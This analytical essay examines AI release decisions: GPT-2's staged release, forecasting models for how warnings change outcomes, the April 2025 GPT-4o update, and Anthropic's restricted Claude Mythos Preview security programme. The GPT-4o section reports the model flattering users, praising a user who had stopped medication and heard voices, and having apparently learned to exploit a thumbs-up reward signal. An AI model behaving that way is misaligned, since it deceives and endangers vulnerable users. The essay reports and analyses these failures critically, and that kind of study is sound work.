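Some companies delayed or withheld their own models. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule, although it thought the danger of fake news was overemphasised. The chip maker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights, which an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity.

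Others were less cooperative. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. They withheld the largest version from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and intended to publish it. OpenAI's head of policy explained the possible misuses to him in a call, and he still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make far more capable AI safe, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that researchers needed a habit of caution before they built something worse. That changed his mind at once. (His model turned out to be much weaker than he had believed.)

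On 22 August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model the same size as the full GPT-2, with generally slightly worse test results. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger one. Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed public access to a model like the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months, and calls the release a partial success. By November OpenAI could no longer limit public access to this capability, and it said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

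OpenAI had expected others to replicate GPT-2, but it had not mentioned that withholding the model might encourage them to do so. Leahy told Shevlane that the mystery around GPT-2 made copying it attractive, and the Grover and Brown teams built their own models partly because they could not get adequate access to OpenAI's. Google's cloud business also had an immediate interest. It gave Leahy about $43,000 worth of computing and the Brown students about $500,000 worth, apparently to show off its chips, and asked the students to release their model quietly.

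Wider access for researchers might have removed one of these motives. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral board to decide who may study a model early, so that auditors wouldn't have to fear losing access over unflattering results. But every extra copy of a model can leak. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

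### Why was there so little misuse?

The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence that OpenAI's warning was wrong, although that is the simplest explanation. Solaiman and colleagues found that it was still hard to make GPT-2 produce convincing messages reliably without a person checking them, so it offered spammers less than OpenAI had feared. But OpenAI could see mainly the people least able to misuse the model, and Solaiman and colleagues thought that well-funded groups, such as those backed by states, were the most likely to have both the means and the motive.

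Staging may instead have worked by keeping the best version from people who would have misused it. The Cornell scores are some evidence against this, because the public had the 774-million-parameter version from August and readers found it almost as credible as the full model. The Brown release is further evidence against it, because anyone could download that close substitute for almost 11 weeks before OpenAI's final release, and OpenAI still saw no misuse. If lack of access to the weights had been the main obstacle, some misuse should have followed, although 11 weeks is a short time to build a spam or propaganda operation around a new tool.

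The warning may also have changed what people did. Other companies kept models back, researchers worked on detection, and some readers may have become more suspicious of what they read. But the warning also seems to have made some people more interested in the model. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk of misuse on the forums to media attention after the launch, and Leahy was drawn to the model because it was off limits. It isn't clear whether the warning reduced or increased the danger on balance.

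OpenAI could have warned the public or kept quiet, and could have staged the release or published everything at once. The table shows how much misuse each explanation, taken alone, predicts for each combination.

| Explanation | Warning, staged release | Warning, immediate release | No warning, staged release | No warning, immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse was never likely | Little | Little | Little | Little |
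| Staging prevented misuse | Little | Much | Little | Much |
| The warning prevented misuse | Little | Little | Much | Much |

Only the first combination happened, and all three explanations predict little misuse there. More monitoring in 2019 would have made it more certain that there was little misuse, but it could not have shown what would have happened under the other combinations. The explanations can also be true together. Hugging Face and AI21 held back because OpenAI had both issued a warning and staged its release, so their restraint can't be credited to the warning or the staging alone.

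A useful comparison would have needed several models of similar ability, released in different ways. For instance, developers could have randomly chosen which language versions of a model to publish immediately and which to release in stages, then compared the amount of machine-written spam in each language. This could have tested staging reasonably well, but it would have been worse at testing the warning, because news spreads easily between languages.

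Someone would also have had to count the machine-written text, starting before February. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95 per cent of the time. If its error rate were the same for human and machine text, and one post in 1,000 were machine-written, then in 100,000 posts it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones, but also 4,995 written by people. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged posts would be machine-written. A platform could still have estimated the total from a rise in the share of flagged posts, but in this example the share would have risen only from 5.00 to 5.09 per cent, and a small change in how people write could produce the same rise.

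### How a forecast can allow for its own effect

Two papers from 1954 showed that people's reactions to a public forecast, such as acting to prevent a predicted harm, do not necessarily make it wrong. They were Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and an article on election polls by Herbert Simon. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which nobody reacts to, from public ones, which can change the outcome. They then looked for a public prediction that would still come true after people had reacted to it.

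Suppose that a model would cause 10 units of harm if nobody issued a forecast. Let f be the harm that a forecaster announces and a the harm that then occurs. People take precautions in proportion to the forecast, and k measures how strongly they react:

a = 10 − kf, but never below zero.

A forecast of 10 is correct only as long as it stays private. A public forecast is correct if the actual harm, a, equals the forecast, f, so f must be 10/(1 + k). If k is 0.5, the forecaster can announce 6.7, people will take some precautions, and 6.7 units of harm will follow. If k is 1.5, the correct public forecast is 4.

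The proof works for any unbroken curve, not only straight lines. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, reproduces the drawing Simon used to show this. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1, and a diagonal where the two are equal. People's reaction is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

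The condition about breaks matters because a sudden jump in the reaction can make every public forecast wrong. If online platforms ignore every forecast below 5 and stop all misuse at 5 or above, a forecast of 4 leads to 10 units of harm and a forecast of 6 leads to none, so no public forecast is correct. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think that social reactions are so rarely continuous that the theorem hardly ever applies. That seems too strong for a large public, where people have different thresholds and the total reaction is fairly smooth, but it is a serious objection when a few companies or one regulator decides. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different limit in a model of a whole economy, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

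Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. In the example, this means knowing k, which OpenAI had no way to know in February 2019 because no AI company had issued a warning quite like this before.

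### Revising the forecast at each stage

A forecaster who doesn't know k could try to learn from experience by announcing a forecast, measuring the harm that follows, and announcing that measurement as the next forecast. This works when k = 0.5. A first forecast of 10 leads to 5 units of harm, so the second forecast is 5, which leads to 7.5 units. The next forecasts are 7.5, 6.25 and 6.9, and they approach 6.7.

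With k = 1.5, it fails badly. A forecast of 10 frightens people so much that no harm occurs. The forecaster then forecasts 0, everybody relaxes, and 10 units of harm follow. The forecasts swing between 10 and 0 forever, although 4 would have been correct. Starting close to 4 doesn't help. A forecast of 4.1 leads to 3.85, then 4.23, then 3.66, until the swings are as wide as before. Each revision multiplies the distance from the self-consistent forecast by k and reverses its direction, so the distance shrinks only if k is less than 1.

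Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that introduced the field's name, proved a general version of this result. They studied prediction models that change the data they later learn from. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data again and again. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining settles on a stable model if

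ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ is the least amount by which the penalty for errors curves, and β limits how quickly the slope of that penalty can change. For the squared error, a very common penalty, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. In the example ε is k, which gives the same answer as the arithmetic. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining can fail to settle when ε is at least γ/β.

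In a staged release, a developer therefore shouldn't forecast the next stage's harm from the latest stage alone. When people react strongly to warnings, a stage may show little harm because of the last warning, and announcing that the danger has passed can bring it back. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that retraining settles in a wider range of cases when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. In the example with k = 1.5, a forecaster who announces the average harm of the last two rounds approaches 4, but the forecasts take ten revisions to stay within 1 unit of it, and GPT-2 had only four releases.

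The mathematics also assumes that people react to the same forecast the same way each time. OpenAI released a more capable model at each stage, so both the 10 and the k could have changed between February and November. A developer in that position would learn more by asking people what they did because of the warning. If platforms say they hired moderators or installed a detector after reading it, that is some evidence about k, and the developer can get it without waiting for several rounds of harm.

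A self-consistent forecast can still be a poor one. Suppose an event happens half the time when the forecast is 50 per cent and never happens when the forecast is zero. Both forecasts are accurate given their own effects, but under the first, nobody can tell whether the event will happen. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecast can pass demanding tests of this kind of accuracy and still have the largest expected error of any available forecast, once its effects are counted.

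### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

With k = 1.5, a forecaster who announces 4 units of harm is accurate, because people then suffer 4 units. If the forecaster announces 10, no harm occurs and the forecast is completely wrong. A forecaster who cares mainly about preventing harm will therefore be tempted to exaggerate. Even one who honestly reports the danger as it stood before the warning will look like an exaggerator afterwards.

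A successful warning can make people respond less to the next one. Suppose that people remember a forecast of 10 followed by no harm, conclude that it was a false alarm, and react only a third as strongly next time, so that k falls from 1.5 to 0.5. A second forecast of 10 then leaves 5 units of harm instead of none. If people had stopped listening altogether, it would leave 10. The more of the predicted harm the first warning prevented, the more mistaken it looks. Palacio-Vera describes the same problem in social science, where a correct theory can seem to fail a test because people acted on its prediction.

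A forecaster can reduce the problem by giving two numerical forecasts beforehand, one that assumes nobody acts and a lower one that assumes particular people take particular precautions. Others can then check whether those people took them. OpenAI's 2019 warning included neither forecast, so everyone could interpret the quiet months as they liked.

Many researchers distrusted the GPT-2 warning, but that does not show that it weakened later ones. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academics who study language software had reacted largely negatively, and that some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Howard wrote this on 15 February, one day after the announcement, when nobody yet knew whether any misuse would follow, so the distrust cannot have been a response to a false alarm. Shevlane offers a better explanation, that researchers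 compete for credit and a company that calls its own work dangerously new is also claiming a breakthrough.

Shevlane also quotes a researcher who wrote in 2020 that people would stop taking the field seriously if its researchers warned of human-level AI after every advance. This resembles the false-alarm argument, but the researcher was predicting a loss of trust rather than reporting one, and was not writing specifically about GPT-2.

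At least some large companies did not behave as if OpenAI's warning had been discredited. In early 2020, after OpenAI had reported little misuse, Google withheld the weights of a new chatbot and Microsoft withheld those of a 17-billion-parameter language model. Google cited safety and bias, and an OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Microsoft made its decision because of concerns about the risks of generated text. Both companies may also have had commercial reasons to keep the weights, and their caution is weak evidence of what journalists, officials or the public believed.

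An experiment could measure the effect more directly. Researchers could tell a random half of a group about GPT-2 and what OpenAI reported in November, then show everyone the same new warning, such as Anthropic's about Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and ask what precautions they would take. If those told about GPT-2 would take fewer precautions, the old warning is weakening the new one. Researchers could tell a third group the same story but add that precautions may have prevented the harm, to test whether this explanation restores any trust.

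## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a trial that measured approval

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the default ChatGPT model for most users. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulses, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Unlike the release of GPT-2, this release included a trial with a comparison group, and OpenAI published its reasons for going ahead within about a week. This makes it a fairly good test of the prediction that a trial will not correct a mistake that is also built into the trial.

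### The checks before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of checks. Staff began with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions that a model answers before any customer uses it. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good.

Expert testers then talked with the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

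A bad result in OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch. These tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, but they also included questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block releases. It had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, discouraged sycophancy.

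The last check was an A/B test on a small number of users. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the product. The users seemed to like the new version.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds that engineers had made many versions and put only a handful of high scorers into the A/B test. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

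### Overruling the testers

OpenAI now had good numbers, but a few experts were uneasy. It considered withholding the update based on the experts' subjective impressions alone, but launched it because the trial users had responded well. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, and a member of that team said the team had found HH off. Both accounts can be true if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but did not record it as a test result. The difference matters because people who approve a launch are more likely to act on "this model flatters people" than on "something feels off".

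OpenAI's decision was less careless than it may sound. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about how companies train language models, points out that new models often behave oddly and that relying on a gut feeling seems risky when almost every measurement looks good. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, says OpenAI could check hundreds of signals. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers complain about nine in ten of the faulty updates and a third of the sound ones. An update that testers complained about would then have only a 23 per cent chance of having a serious fault.

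But 23 per cent is more than twice the starting risk, and OpenAI had a third option besides launching and withholding. It could have asked the testers what was bothering them and spent a few days measuring it, since delaying a routine update that long would have done little harm. Flattery is easy to provoke, so OpenAI could have given both versions 200 bad business plans and counted how many each one praised. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own.

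### How thumbs-up ratings changed the training

After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a request, software scores them on several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

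A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen when nobody has touched the main reward itself. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the signal based on ratings scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total weight that goes to the ratings, the two scores are:

Honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

Flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

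The flattering answer scores higher when w exceeds one third. Suppose engineers make two changes, each of which moves a fifth of the total weight from the main reward to signals that favour agreement. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, by 0.74 to 0.66, but both together put the flattering answer ahead, by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then repeatedly pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's early assessment was similar. The changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness had each looked beneficial alone, but each may have helped tip the balance when combined. Employees told the Times, more simply, that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Lambert suspects that the model learned to exploit the new signal because it was the easiest to satisfy. He also cites AI researcher John Schulman's remark that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes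 the request and rates the answer. ChatGPT users rate the answers to their own requests, and someone who asks whether their poem is good is not a neutral judge of the reply.

OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval, and it repeated the mistake by measuring approval in the A/B test. Approval can rise because answers have become more useful or because they have become more flattering, and the test could not distinguish between these causes, however many people took part.

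Choosing among several versions made this worse. If five candidates are equally useful but differ in how much they flatter, a company that picks the most popular one will tend to pick the most flattering one, even if none of its engineers wanted a flattering model.

Trial users liked HH, but the public seemed to hate it. Time may partly explain the difference. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Compliments that please users at first can seem suspicious after many repetitions. But the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical, and most people may still have liked HH on the day OpenAI withdrew it. If so, the A/B test measured approval correctly, but approval was a poor guide to whether the model was good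 for people.

### Finding 70 people among 100,000

Flattery annoys most users but can be dangerous for a few. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. People with psychosis lose touch with reality, and people with mania are abnormally elated, driven or irritable.

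OpenAI measured this figure after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so it is not the rate for April. It covers possible signs, not diagnoses, and many of these people would have been ill even without a chatbot. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the estimate considerably. The figure is still adequate for a rough calculation.

OpenAI has not said how many people took part in its A/B test. If 100,000 people used a new version for a week and another 100,000 stayed on the old one, about 70 people in each group would show such signs. Suppose 70 per cent of users are satisfied with the old version, and the new one leaves all 70 vulnerable people in its group dissatisfied without changing anyone else's opinion. Satisfaction would fall from 70 to 69.95 per cent. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.2 percentage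 points between groups of this size, so nobody would notice the drop. Average satisfaction might even rise, since people whose delusions the chatbot supports may be delighted with it.

The same trial could reveal much more if someone counted the crises themselves. If the new version increased them by half, there would be about 105 cases in the group using it and 70 in the other, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in 100. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a smaller increase of 10 per cent, the company would need about 2.4 million users in each group, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

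Finding the cases would take both software and human reviewers. Suppose the software catches 90 per cent of the 70 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 1,060 people, 63 of whom were really showing signs. Five reviewers spending ten minutes on each person could finish in a week. Users might reasonably object to strangers reading their most private conversations, so a company would need strict rules about who could see them.

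In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company's systems may nevertheless have held some of the evidence. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, killed himself that April after talking with ChatGPT about suicide. According to Fortune's (2025) report on his parents' lawsuit, OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. If that is right, OpenAI had software that could recognise such messages before it had people who used the results to find users in danger.

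The rarity of these crises does not explain why the trial missed the sycophancy itself. Flattery was common, quick to appear, and noticeable enough that ordinary users spotted it within two days, so even a small trial should have caught it.

### The rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. One user had asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT had replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking their medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and the chatbot congratulated them on speaking their truth.

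Late on Sunday night OpenAI tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could withdraw the update this quickly only because it had kept the weights private.

However, OpenAI also went from a small trial to all its users in only about a day. If it had stopped at 5 per cent over the weekend, 25 million people would have received HH, more than enough to produce complaints, and the other 475 million would never have used it.

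Open-ended complaints therefore revealed a problem the fixed measures had missed, as the account of error predicts. This happened only after release, and mainly because the flattery was ridiculous enough for people to share. A version that flattered people more subtly might have stayed in use much longer.

The rollback did not end the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains over its predecessor in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o stayed the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

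Some of the harm came before the April update, HH, so HH cannot explain it. Altman and other executives had begun to receive strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before HH reached the public. HH made an existing fault worse for a few days, and it can explain only a small part of what happened during the following months.

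### Error, interest and what OpenAI already knew

Error explains the most here, because OpenAI treated approval in a short trial as evidence that the model was good for people, and used similar evidence to train it. OpenAI also made an error of habit. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024 and expected this one to be fairly subtle, but concluded afterwards that there was no such thing as a small launch.

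The case for immediate interest rests mainly on the Times investigation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and found that the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. OpenAI's spokesperson defended it as a sign that people found ChatGPT useful, which is partly true, since people do return to things that help them. But OpenAI had reason to doubt the measure. In the autumn of 2024, its researchers and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 others for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, since loneliness may lead to heavy use as easily as heavy use leads to loneliness, but it does show that a higher return rate was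 not necessarily a good sign.

Lambert disagrees that engagement was the motive. He blames a simple error in training and testing, and says people who train model behaviour at the leading companies told him that keeping users hooked was not remotely on their minds. He also notes that heavy use costs OpenAI money. His sources may well be right about their own motives, but return rates could still have influenced the release if someone else used them to choose which version to ship. The four employees who spoke to the Times describe return rates as part of HH's success.

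The available evidence does not show whether the people who approved HH had considered the risk and discounted it, or had not considered it at all. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. The memo makes it plausible that commercial pressure affects decisions at OpenAI, but it was written six months after the update and so cannot explain the decision to approve HH. Georgetown Law also cites a Financial Times report, from two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. More time on the same tests would not have helped much, because none of them measured sycophancy.

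The choice to keep GG looks more like a case of interest than of error. By then OpenAI knew that its recent versions flattered people too much, and it accepted the flattery to get better mathematics and coding. That could have been defensible if the flattery were merely irritating. Whether it was defensible here depends on how seriously the company took the emails from March.

Basic values may have played some part. In 2020 OpenAI's staff argued over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to offer people artificial friends. Some employees thought this was too risky for vulnerable users, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The second view gives a principled reason to trust users' approval, since it treats users as the best judges of what is good for them. There is no evidence that anyone made this argument about HH.

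Ignorance only partly explains the harm, because a researcher had identified the danger of sycophantic models in 2021 and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, told the Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In de Zwart's terms, the harm was unintended but partly anticipated.

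OpenAI only partly foresaw the harm, because it is possible to foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing that a particular update will cause it. OpenAI says it had not recognised how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. It also did not know how often conversations went badly wrong. In Merton's scheme, both gaps count as ignorance rather than chance, because the company had the conversations and could have studied a sample.

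### Once OpenAI started measuring

OpenAI's later results show how much it could learn once it tested for problems in how its models handled mental health. For its October 2025 study, it wrote more than 1,000 difficult conversations on the subject and had software grade the answers. The August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 27 per cent of them, and the October version in 92 per cent. On conversations about emotional reliance, in which a person becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of the rest of their life, the score rose from 50 to 97 per cent.

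Those gains deserve some suspicion, for the same reason as the thumbs-up ratings. A company that improves a model using its own definition of a good answer, and then grades it by that definition, will tend to see progress. Clinicians also compared the models and found a smaller improvement. The new GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health, and 42 per cent fewer in those about emotional reliance. The clinicians' judgments are imperfect too, since they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

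People outside the company also found GPT-5 safer. Nina Vasan is a psychiatrist whose Stanford laboratory worked with the advocacy group Common Sense Media to compare the two models. She said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI reports that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty.

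It is still unclear how much harm the chatbot caused. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't be used to calculate a rate, and some of the people might have become ill anyway. OpenAI's weekly estimate covers far more people (0.07 per cent of 800 million users, or 560,000) but lacks a comparison group, which the April A/B test had. If OpenAI kept the records, it could still compare signs of crisis among users who got HH and users who did not, although a small trial would reveal only a large difference.

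Some users disliked the safer model because they found it cold. In October Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality. By then OpenAI had learned to measure the harm, but it still had a strong commercial reason to please users.

### The promises and the lawsuits

OpenAI promised that behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, could block a launch even when the A/B test looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to expert testers, and explain the known limitations of even minor updates. In some cases it planned an extra "alpha" phase, in which interested users could try a model and comment on it before launch. The blocking rule addresses the error most directly, because it lets a tester's judgement count against a favourable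 average. The alpha phase would help less if the volunteers were enthusiasts who liked being flattered.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing all this. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that reuses OpenAI's title, the programmer Willison (2025) found the company's first statement thin but compared the second to a good engineering report after a system failure. Other developers could learn from the second statement that their own A/B tests might have the same weakness. Whether incident-reporting laws would require such an account is a separate question.

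It is harder to say how far OpenAI kept its promises. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. By October OpenAI had taken one concrete step, adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models, but it did not say in its announcement what score would stop a release. The most convincing evidence would be OpenAI postponing a launch, against its commercial interest, because of a behaviour test.

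Eight American states alleged the opposite in October 2026. Their attorneys general said in their complaints that OpenAI hurried from one release to the next with too little safety testing, and that it used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to increase engagement (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. The eight states share lawyers and much of their text, so their complaints are better read as one set of allegations than as eight separate confirmations. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

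Families and individual users have sued as well. Raine's parents did so in August 2025, and lawyers filed seven more cases in November, claiming that OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings about sycophancy, as Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, a year after the rollback, so the litigation now extends well beyond the update. A separate federal case, over a man who killed his mother and himself, is also proceeding after the judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause it, according to Daily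 Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

A central dispute in the San Francisco cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless, so the families could win some claims without proving what anyone at OpenAI foresaw. If ChatGPT is a service, they would have to rely more on negligence, and what the company knew would matter a great deal. Courts can order companies to hand over internal messages. If the lawyers obtain the Slack channel about HH, it could show whether the people who approved the launch had read the word "sycophancy" beforehand.

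## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: early access for software defenders

OpenAI moved its GPT-4o update from a small trial to every user in about a day. A year later, Anthropic did nearly the opposite with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. On 7 April 2026, it announced that a few dozen organisations would have access to the model and that it did not plan a general release. Anthropic already believed the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so this stage was mainly meant to let the maintainers of important software repair flaws before attackers had anything similar, rather than to learn about the model.

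### Who had access

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker steal data, crash a machine or take control of it. Anyone who knows about the flaw can use it until someone writes a repair, called a patch, and users install it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and said that more than 40 other organisations also had access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The flaws the model had already found included a 27-year-old one that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

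On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it moved the members into a larger programme with three levels of trusted access, open to security professionals who qualify. A related model, Fable 5, was released publicly in June and then suspended, which makes it harder to say when the defenders' head start ended.

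Reports that outsiders used Mythos Preview without permission are hard to assess. Anthropic did not mention any such case in its May and June updates, but a company has little reason to publicise one. Some unauthorised use would not be surprising. If each of 200 organisations had an independent 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one intrusion would be 87 per cent. An intrusion would be less serious than a leak of the weights because Anthropic could close the intruder's account, but the intruder might already have found something useful.

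### Reconciling the counts

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Outsiders can follow only this part of the work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's public records do not include flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

Anthropic's update of 22 May 2026, titled *Project Glasswing* like the announcement, gives the first results. The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic applied the proportion of 1,094 in 1,752 to all 6,202 and forecast nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The forecast assumes that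 the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones, which may be wrong if the reviewers started with the most promising.

The 1,587 valid flaws are not the same count as the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by the same date. The 1,596 include flaws of every severity, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 of those reports without an outside check, at the maintainers' request. Maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596, including 75 of the 530 that Anthropic classed as serious.

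Anthropic (2026) published the totals for all severities on a dashboard in May and had updated them by November. The later totals include flaws that other Claude models found.

| Count, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside firms had checked | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Flaws that they had confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
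| Reports that maintainers had answered | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of fixes, 217. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, took that number from Anthropic's ledger, a separate public list of flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that the ledger also held 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. Together the two figures make 5,083 reported flaws, four fewer than the dashboard's 5,087, so the real difference between the two records is in how many flaws they count as fixed.

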